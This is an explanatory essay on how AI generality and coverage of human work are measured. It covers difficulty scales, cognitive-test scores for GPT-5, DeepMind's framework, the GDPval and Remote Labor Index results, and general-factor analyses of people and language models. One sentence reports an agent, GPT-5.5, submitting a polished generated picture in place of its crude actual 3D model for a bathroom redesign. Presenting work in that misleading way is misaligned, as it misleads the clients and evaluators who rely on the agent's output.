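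The third test reanalysed object recognition data from 1,472 people, five macaque monkeys and six artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The viewer saw a distorted picture of, for example, a zebra for a tenth of a second, then chose between clear pictures of a zebra and a dromedary. More distortion made an item harder. People had the highest capability and the highest generality, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.92.

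That correlation is less impressive than it looks. The researchers treated all the people as one group and all the monkeys as another, so it rests on only eight points. The items also covered only a small range of difficulty. A group that gets nearly everything right on such a test has few failures, usually on the hardest items, which makes it look general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the design alone might have produced the correlation. They also found that people and monkeys always scored above 60 percent on the easiest items, while none of the networks did.

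A study of ten rats shows how a pass mark can mislead when success doesn't fall off sharply. The rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, with up to 72 smells to remember. The usual score is the number of correct answers in a row from the start, minus one. A rat that errs on the third trial scores 1, even if it gets the next 30 right. The rats' success declined only slightly as the number of smells grew, whereas the score would make sense if they remembered perfectly up to some limit and then failed. Their normalised generality averaged 0.28.

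Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, though there are exceptions. In one benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people with similar capability. Most of the tests involve a single type of problem, so being general at mazes means being reliable across mazes and doesn't show that someone can also translate a letter or comfort a friend. The tests also compare different individuals, so they can't show how making one system more capable would affect its generality.

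### Choosing a difficulty scale

These measures depend heavily on how we number the difficulties. The first and third systems in the table above both have a capability of 5. The first does every item up to difficulty 5, and the third does half the items at every level. If we replace each difficulty h with h²/10, the items stay in the same order and the scale still runs from 0 to 10, but the first system's capability falls to 2.5 while the third's stays at 5. If we replace h with √(10h) instead, the first system's capability rises to 7.1, above the third's 5.

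The first system's spread is zero on all three scales, because on each it does every item up to some point and none after it. So the order of the items is enough to show that a system is perfectly general. To tell which of two systems is more capable, we may also need to know how far apart the difficulties are, which is why Thorndike and colleagues worked so hard to get equal units.

Different ideas of difficulty can also change the order. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with the iris data, a set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They took the answers of 419 programs that tried to identify each flower's species, and measured difficulty in two ways. On the first scale, a flower is hard if many of the ten flowers most like it belong to other species. On the second, it is hard if a decision tree, which sorts flowers by a series of questions about their measurements,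 needs many of them to classify it.

| | Similar flowers of other species | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable program | a neural network | a linear discriminant |
| Most general program | a decision tree combined with naive Bayes | a support vector machine |

The last two rows name standard types of classification program. On the first scale, more capable programs tended to be less general, while on the second they were slightly more general. Changing the scale changed which program was best on both measures, even though the programs' answers stayed the same.

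The choice of difficulty measure doesn't always matter much. For a set of Atari video games, the researchers derived difficulty once by comparing programs with a human player and once by ranking the players' scores. Average generality was 0.88 with the first method and 0.83 with the second, and the correlations between generality and capability were −0.01 and −0.17.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the difficulty scale matters and still needs much work. They recommend basing it where possible on the items themselves, such as their size, how distorted they are, or the memory and computation needed to solve them. Scales based on success rates change with the population tested. For example, adding a thousand copies of an odd program that can do only a few hard items would make those items look easy. The researchers also want tests to range from items that every system can do to items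 that none can. They think even imperfect scales can be useful for re-examining old results, and suggest that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible.

This defence of the method is reasonable, but it leaves low scores hard to interpret. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat average generality partly as a sign of how well the difficulty scale explains a group's results. The maze score of 0.31 could therefore mean that people are inconsistent at mazes, or that size and number of steps poorly predict which mazes people find hard. Trying several plausible scales would help, because a low score on all of them would be harder to attribute to the scale.

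For a broad list of human tasks, the choice of how to measure difficulty could decide the result. Suppose a machine proves theorems but can't fold a shirt. If difficulty depends on how many adults fail, folding is easy and the machine has low generality. If it depends on the computation needed, folding may be one of the hardest tasks on the list, as Moravec's paradox suggests, and the same machine could look quite general. ADeLe's separate demand scales avoid ranking all tasks in a single order, but none of them covers tasks like folding a shirt.

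## What current measurements of AI coverage report

In September and October 2025, researchers published three figures for GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. It scored 57 percent on adapted cognitive tests. In a second test, its work matched or beat a professional's on 38.8 percent of workplace tasks. In a third, it completed 1.7 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. The model was the same, so the differences must come from the tasks, the marking and the test conditions.

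### Scores from human cognitive tests

The 57 percent is the "AGI score" that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *A Definition of AGI*. They based the score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. The theory puts narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits, at the bottom level, broad ones such as reasoning in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent.

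Hendrycks and colleagues turned the middle level into ten domains worth 10 points each, and divided each domain into narrower abilities worth 1 to 6 points each. A full score represents the proficiency of a well-educated adult who has mastered every domain.

| Domain | Example of an item | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
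| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
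| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points (97 percent) for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It earned 28 of the 70 points (40 percent) in the other seven domains.

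Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the user has to explain the background again in every conversation. Users can work around this by putting whole documents or codebases into the conversation, so that the model relies on its working memory instead. The researchers consider this workaround expensive and expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

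The AGI score gives partial credit within each domain, so it isn't quite coverage. If each domain were instead pass or fail, GPT-5's coverage would be 20 percent with a pass mark of 100 percent, 30 percent with a pass mark of 80, 50 percent with a pass mark of 60, and 80 percent with a pass mark of 40.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe types of task and give examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise the score by training a model on the questions. But two graders can reach different results, and this may have happened for at least one ability.

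Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for adaptation, which is worth 1 point. Their example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule. The tester says only "right" or "wrong", and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 worked out all six rules in an easy version of a card-sorting test and all eight in another, with about 82 percent of its answers correct. The two groups may have presented the cards differently or used different settings. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the software sets how much the model reasons before it answers.

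The published scores are now old. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used the 2025 figures. Newer models would presumably score higher, though the gains would probably be uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described leading systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

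### How the averaging decides the result

Adding up ten scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its total would fall from 57 percent to zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the simple average flatters uneven systems. In people, he points out, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability tends to limit others. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

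average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

Rather than choose one exponent, Fourati takes the average of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. He used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had a total of 58 percent:

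| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 percent here rather than zero because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of a full score. The size of this floor strongly affects the result. With the published scores that total 57 percent, a floor of one millionth gives a geometric mean of 15 percent, one thousandth gives 31 percent and one hundredth gives 39 percent. A floor of one hundredth would also raise the combined measure from about 24 to about 36 percent. The tests can't show whether GPT-5's ability to store memories is a millionth or a hundredth of an adult's, because either would score zero.

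Dividing the domains differently has an even larger effect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities and treats long-term storage and retrieval as one of them, while Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two. If we merge the two, GPT-5 scores 20 percent on the combined domain. Its ordinary mean rises only from 57 to 61 percent, but its geometric mean rises from zero to 54 percent.

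Small improvements can produce similar jumps. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent for memory storage. Using GPT-5's published scores for the other abilities, the model's ordinary mean would be 60 percent, 3 points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean would be 54 percent instead of zero. Fourati regards this sensitivity as an advantage because it directs attention to a system's weakest abilities. But it would also make adding a basic memory feature appear to cover about half the distance to human-level intelligence.

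The measure also gives strange results for people. A blind lawyer with full marks in the nine other domains would have an ordinary mean of 90 percent, a geometric mean of zero without a floor, and a score of about 38 percent on Fourati's combined measure. Yet most people would say she has general intelligence, because she has found other ways to do much of what sighted people do by looking.

Fourati notes that GPT-5's scores on some difficult reasoning tests are closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak support for the lower figure, because the same percentage on two tests needn't represent the same level of ability.

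Fourati is right that an average can hide a disabling weakness, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They say a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. The best single number depends on the work. If a job requires remembering last week's decisions, excellent mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory, so the weakest score matters most. For someone who wants help with many separate short tasks, the ordinary mean is a better guide.

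### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, divides thinking into ten faculties instead of giving a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic eight.

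Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. The people should be representative of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. For each faculty, the testers would report what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The researchers recommend using unpublished tasks, so that no system has seen the answers, and having an independent organization check the tasks and results.

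Measuring what people can actually do would improve on the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of what a well-educated adult should be able to do, but their score doesn't measure how many adults can do it. A machine that scores 57 percent could be far behind nearly everyone in some domains and ahead of nearly everyone in others.

A system above the median in all ten faculties would have a more even profile than most people do. The DeepMind researchers say it would match at least half of the sample, which understates how demanding the standard is. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so the real proportion would be much higher, but still below half.

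The two frameworks also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking things up in an outside source as a workaround that hides a weak memory. The DeepMind researchers want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools. A model that saves notes to a file and reads them the following week could therefore get more credit for memory under DeepMind's framework. DeepMind's approach is better for predicting what a product can do, but the researchers acknowledge that it makes intelligence depend on the software around a model, much as a person would count as more intelligent when using a calculator.

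Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten domains, but the DeepMind researchers measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5's average across the nine domains other than speed is 60 percent.

The paper gives profiles only for three hypothetical systems. According to the paper, existing tests left large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so much of the work of applying the framework is writing new tests.

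### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. A machine could therefore match a person's score on a digit-memory test without having the other abilities that usually come with that score.

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups, so that two test takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of passing an item whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that, until someone has checked that this holds between people and machines, a machine's score on a human test doesn't mean what the same score would mean for a person. Aguilera Briones also considers it an open question whether the AGI score meets this condition, and adds that decades of research on people can't settle it.

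In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-4 got full marks for writing clear paragraphs but zero for recognizing letters, which included items like finding the missing letter in "do_r". Hardly anyone who writes well would fail at that, so a psychologist might have wrongly inferred from GPT-4's writing that it could spell out words. GPT-4 had trouble because it processes text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. GPT-5 no longer shows this particular mismatch, as it got full marks for both.

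The clearest failures in other studies come from tests of personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models filled in a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't group into the five traits that psychologists find in people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and the relation was sometimes negative.

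These results apply only partly to tests of ability, because a model can describe itself as kind without being kind but can't solve an equation by claiming that it can. A more relevant question is whether the same items are hard for people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes research in which models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though results varied widely between subjects and tests. In one study it cites, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which examines how well models mark short written answers, found no reliable relation between the items that human markers disagreed about and the items that models marked badly.

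How much measurement invariance matters depends on how people use the score. If GPT-5 solves two hundred varied algebra problems, it can do problems of that type, whether or not it does them as people do. Measurement invariance becomes essential when someone infers from the algebra that GPT-5 can do other things good mathematicians can do. The AGI score encourages such inferences because names like "working memory" refer to abilities that people use in almost everything. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing items to check for memorized answers, which is a useful precaution but can't show which untested tasks a machine will be able to do.

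### The employment test and GDPval

One way to avoid the problem is to test machines directly on work that people do for pay. Nilsson's 2005 employment test does this by measuring the fraction of jobs a machine can do acceptably. In a sentence quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, he says that truly human-level systems "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". The test requires no theory of the mind, and employers already have ways of deciding whether work is good enough.

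Measuring coverage by occupation still requires weights. A machine that could replace every cashier but no astronaut would cover half of those two occupations if each occupation counts once, but almost all of the jobs in them if each worker counts once. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a similar standard, under which an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and judges that current systems clearly don't meet it. That judgement concerns a threshold and doesn't give a fraction. Measuring the fraction would require placing machines in hundreds of occupations for long enough to see how well they perform, so researchers have tested samples of work instead.

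OpenAI released one such sample, GDPval, in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, each of which contributes more than 5 percent of U.S. gross domestic product. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI tested GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini on real-world tasks*, OpenAI drew on O*NET and government employment data, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task ends in a product such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a customer support conversation.

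There are 30 tasks for each occupation, but Gizmodo reports that the published comparison used five from each, or 220 in all. Professionals from the same field compared the machine's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and rated the machine's as better, equally good or worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47.6 percent of the tasks. CoinGeek reports 38.8 percent for GPT-5, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives 13.7 percent for the older GPT-4o. These models are at least a year old, so the figures are only a starting point for judging current systems.

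Opus 4.1 was closer to professional quality than its score of 47.6 percent suggests, because the human level on this measure is below 100 percent. Suppose two equally good experts did every task and graders compared their work. With no ties, each expert would win about half the time. If one comparison in five were a tie, each would win or tie 60 percent of the time. A machine that scores 60 percent might therefore be no better than a typical expert, who can do all the tasks. So a score of 47.6 percent doesn't mean that the machine can do only about half of them.

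A relative judgement leaves out things that matter to an employer. Slightly worse work may be acceptable, in which case the score is too low. A machine might also produce better work most of the time but occasionally make a disastrous mistake, which counts the same as any other loss in a tally of wins and ties. The graders also saw finished products for tasks that someone had already defined. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI planned broader tests covering more industries and work that requires interaction.

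Chance accounts for little of the result. With 220 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, provided the tasks are a fair sample of the work in those occupations. Nobody can be sure they are, because written, self-contained tasks are much easier to set as test items than difficult phone calls.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs released in October 2025, tests larger pieces of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The Decoder reports that they came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026)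 by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

An AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators compare the result with the work of the paid professional who did the project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

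United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that at launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7 percent. That is six and four projects out of 240, so the difference may well be due to chance.

Newer models have done much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5's result corresponds to 38 successes out of 240 projects, with a margin of error of about 5 points. In July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gave an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5, which covered only 218 of the projects because United States export controls had interrupted the evaluation (新智元). If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, that figure would have been 14.6 percent.

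Some of the improvement may come from better test conditions. The Center gave the new models up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a separate agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The Center found the reviewer helpful, but the published rates don't separate the effect of the models from that of the test conditions.

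The automation rate doesn't measure savings either. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, it would have cost $36,000 to get 38 acceptable results, or about $950 each. The actual cost was lower, because the Center set the budget so that most projects would finish within it. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240.

Checking the work is hard in itself. For a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture that came from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude. The Center also built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On the newer ones it was far too generous:

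| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Both columns rate the same models on the same projects, so the judge more than doubled the apparent coverage by missing faults a client would notice. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center therefore considers it useful for tracking progress but not for measuring how much work a machine can do.

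On this list, agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased. Agents couldn't transcribe music or try out a fast-moving game, which take a skilled person little time, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Human working time therefore predicts little about a machine's success across such a mixed list, though the Center says it works well as a measure of difficulty in particular fields such as programming.

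### Observed use

Records of how people use AI show where they find it worth using, which neither set of tests measures. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, matches conversations with the company's Claude models to the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation.

The share of tasks that appear in records of AI conversations can differ from the share a machine can do. Suppose bookkeepers have 20 tasks and the records contain conversations about eight of them, or 40 percent. The records don't show how good the machine's answers were or whether the bookkeepers used them. The machine may also be able to do some of the other 12 tasks, which bookkeepers might not give it because of privacy rules or habit. And a task that appears in thousands of conversations may take each person only a few minutes a week.

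OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), produced with the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. Budgets may be larger because clients are ordering new kinds of work, or ordering more because each part has become cheaper. Larger budgets don't suggest that AI is simply taking over these projects. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see these effects.

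Many of the Remote Labor Index's projects came from Upwork freelancers too, so the test and the market data partly cover the same kind of work. A machine that can complete only 15.8 percent of such projects on its own could still change demand for most of them by doing part of the work.

### Why the figures differ

The main results, with the choices behind them, are:

| Measure | Task list | Weight | Pass mark | Result | Date |
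|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI score | ten cognitive domains | 10% per domain | well-educated adult, with partial credit | GPT-5: 57% | October 2025 |
| Fourati's measure | the same ten | equal, with a penalty for unevenness | the same | GPT-5: 24% | October 2025 |
| DeepMind framework | ten faculties | no total | percentile of adults with secondary education | hypothetical systems only | March 2026 |
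| GDPval | 220 work products from 44 occupations | equal per task | at least as good as an expert's | GPT-5: 38.8%; Opus 4.1: 47.6% | September 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index at launch | 240 freelance projects | equal per project | at least as good as a paid professional's | GPT-5: 1.7%; Manus: 2.5% | October 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index, newer models | the same 240 | equal per project | the same | Fable 5: 15.8% | mid-2026 |
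| OpenAI and Upwork | uses of ChatGPT and freelance work | no coverage figure | none | changes in demand | November 2026 |

GPT-5 did better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index partly because the two contain different tasks. The Index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio work. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 got only 4 of 10 points for visual processing and 0 of 2 for visual reasoning. GDPval includes tasks such as writing a legal brief, which depends mainly on knowledge and writing, and GPT-5 got 19 of 20 points for those two combined.

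The size of each task also affects measured coverage. A client who orders an animated advertisement needs a story, drawings, movement and a soundtrack that fits. If the machine does three of the four well, partial credit like the AGI score's would give it 75 percent. But the client would probably reject the video, and the Remote Labor Index would count it as zero.

Weighting the tasks differently could also change these results, though by how much is unknown. The Remote Labor Index gives a project worth a few dollars the same weight as one worth thousands. GDPval uses five tasks from each of its 44 occupations in the main comparison, regardless of how many people work in each, and leaves out industries that account for less than 5 percent of the economy.

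These differences make it hard to compare rates of progress. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixfold between October 2025 and mid-2026, a gain of 13 percentage points. OpenAI's result on GDPval less than tripled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, about 15 months apart, but gained 25 points. Measured by ratios, progress looks faster on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, though much of that is because the starting rate was close to zero.

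## Whether success across many tasks reflects one ability or many

A machine that passes a large share of a task list may be using one ability throughout or a separate skill for each kind of task. If it uses one ability, we can expect it to do well on many tasks that nobody has tested, but if its skills are separate, we can infer little about an unrelated task even after it passes a hundred others. Psychologists have argued about the same question in people for more than a century, and researchers now apply their methods to language models.

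### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

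Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g (for general intelligence), contributes to every test:

score = (loading × g) + everything else

The loading is how strongly the test depends on g. "Everything else" includes skills that only this test requires, and luck. If those leftovers are unrelated from one test to the next, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and puzzles 0.6:

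| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

In practice, researchers know the correlations and have to work out the loadings from them. Here they can multiply the two correlations that involve vocabulary and divide by the third: 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of vocabulary's loading, 0.8. A test's squared loading is also the share of its variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for, which is 64 percent for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic and 36 for puzzles, or about 50 percent on average. With more tests, a computer looks for the loadings that most closely reproduce all the correlations. This method is called factor analysis, and the quantity it extracts is the general factor. In people, the general factor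 typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. Such a total always exists, and even with five completely unrelated tests it would capture 20 percent of the variance, so researchers compare their result with what random data would give.

The general factor, g, doesn't seem to depend much on which tests are used. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites a study in which the factors from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95. But he separates this statistical regularity from the claim that a single thing in the mind causes it. Spearman made that claim, and thought of g as a kind of mental energy.

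### Thomson's many small elements

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation. He supposed that the mind has very many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them, so two tests correlate when their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 100 elements. People have more of some and less of others, and how much a person has of one tells you nothing about the rest. A test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses, and each element contributes equally to the differences between people. Two tests each draw 50 elements at random. On average, half of the first test's elements will also be in the second, so the tests share 25:

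correlation = shared elements ÷ elements per test = 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5

That is about what psychologists find in people, though nobody in this example has a general ability. Ten such tests would yield a strong first component that explains about 55 percent of the variance.

The argument also works for tests of different sizes. If two tests use fractions p and q of N elements, they share pqN elements on average, and their correlation is about

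pqN ÷ √(pN × qN) = √p × √q

This is a product of two numbers, one for each test, like Spearman's product of loadings. A vocabulary test that uses 64 percent of the elements, an arithmetic test that uses 49 percent and a puzzle test that uses 36 percent would have average correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same as in the table above. We therefore can't tell from the correlations alone which account is right.

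Thomson's account needs a lot of overlap between tests. If each test drew on only 5 of the 100 elements, the average correlation would be 0.05. Later theories explain the correlations in other ways, for example by supposing that abilities help one another develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history.

Thomson's account also falls between one ability and many separate skills. Someone who does well on many tests probably has many of the elements, and so will probably do well on a new test that draws on the same pool. Coverage would then help predict performance on untested tasks even without a single underlying ability. It would not help if each task relied on a part that no other task used.

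### Thorndike's quantity hypothesis

In their 1927 book, Thorndike and colleagues proposed that a better intellect has more connections but uses no new kind of process. A connection is a link from one idea to another, as when "2 times 5" calls up "10". Under this quantity hypothesis, reasoning uses the same sort of connections as simpler learning but needs many more of them. The orthodox view was that abstraction and reasoning depend on something quite different from the mechanism by which people learn such links. The number of connections a person can form might depend on the number of possible contacts between nerve cells, though the hypothesis didn't require this.

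The claim was about inborn capacity. Much of what people get right depends on training, which is why, according to the book, the average person of the 1920s had better ideas about lightning than Aristotle did.

If reasoning had a source of its own, reasoning tests should correlate more closely with one another than with tests of simple association. J. W. Tilton checked this with 250 boys finishing eighth grade. His reasoning tests were sentence completion, arithmetical problems and analogies. His association tests were vocabulary, routine arithmetic and general information, such as how many legs a crab has. Thorndike and colleagues added similar tests of 100 university students and 126 fifth-grade pupils. The table gives the average correlations:

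| Group | Reasoning with reasoning | Association with association | Reasoning with association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 boys, grade 8 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 100 university students | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 126 pupils, grade 5 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The first two rows are corrected for unreliable measurement, and the third isn't. In every group, reasoning tests correlated about as well with association tests as with one another. Among the boys, the material in the tests affected the correlations more than the type of thinking did. Pairs with similar material, such as sentence completion and vocabulary, averaged 0.71, while the figure of 0.58 is for pairs with different material.

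The researchers then estimated how closely whatever the reasoning tests had in common correlated with whatever the association tests had in common. They got 1.07 for the boys, 0.75 for the students and 0.86 for the fifth-graders. The weighted average, with the boys counting for half, was 0.94. They called the evidence "almost crucial" and took it as proof that reasoning and association have mainly the same cause.

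The combined figure is somewhat too high because it includes the impossible 1.07 for the boys. A second estimate for them, which left out pairs with similar material, was 1.00. The fifth-grade figure includes an arithmetic error and a comparison of reasoning tests with each other, but recalculating it from the printed correlations gives nearly the same result, 0.84. With these changes, the combined figure is about 0.90. Among the students, the estimate ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, depending on which two reasoning tests the researchers used.

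A correlation around 0.90 is still good evidence that whatever makes some people better at association also tends to make them better at reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that the cause is the number of connections, because nobody counted them. Thorndike and colleagues admitted that a general mental energy was a "tolerable" alternative, but dismissed the idea as empty until someone could say what the energy was. Better schools or homes full of books could also have raised both kinds of score.

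The test also couldn't show that reasoning is just more association, because correlations reveal only the causes of differences between people. If reasoning required a special mechanism that worked equally well in every pupil, that mechanism wouldn't affect the correlations. Similarly, every petrol car needs an ignition system, but the ignition doesn't explain why some cars are faster than others. Rejecting a special mechanism would require evidence about how people reason as well as about who reasons better.

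### General factors in language models

Researchers have run the same analysis on language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac collected results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face in March 2024, and 591 remained after they removed near-duplicates. All the correlations between 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but a statistical model with those abilities didn't fit the data.

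Several studies from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed ten widely used benchmarks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) six kinds of creative work, and Krakauer five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
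| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent for another collection of results, though up to three components were stronger than random data would produce. The basic finding has so far held up well, but the exact percentages aren't comparable because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests.

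A general factor accounts for more of the variance in models' scores than in people's, but this may partly reflect differences in the tests rather than a more general intelligence. Many benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less of the random error that weakens correlations. Ilić and Gignac found that the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when they used only the six shortest tests. Their tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and none measured spatial ability. The verbal parts of one standard human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, not far below 0.63. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the strong general factor it found partly as a defect of the benchmarks, since many of them may measure the same thing.

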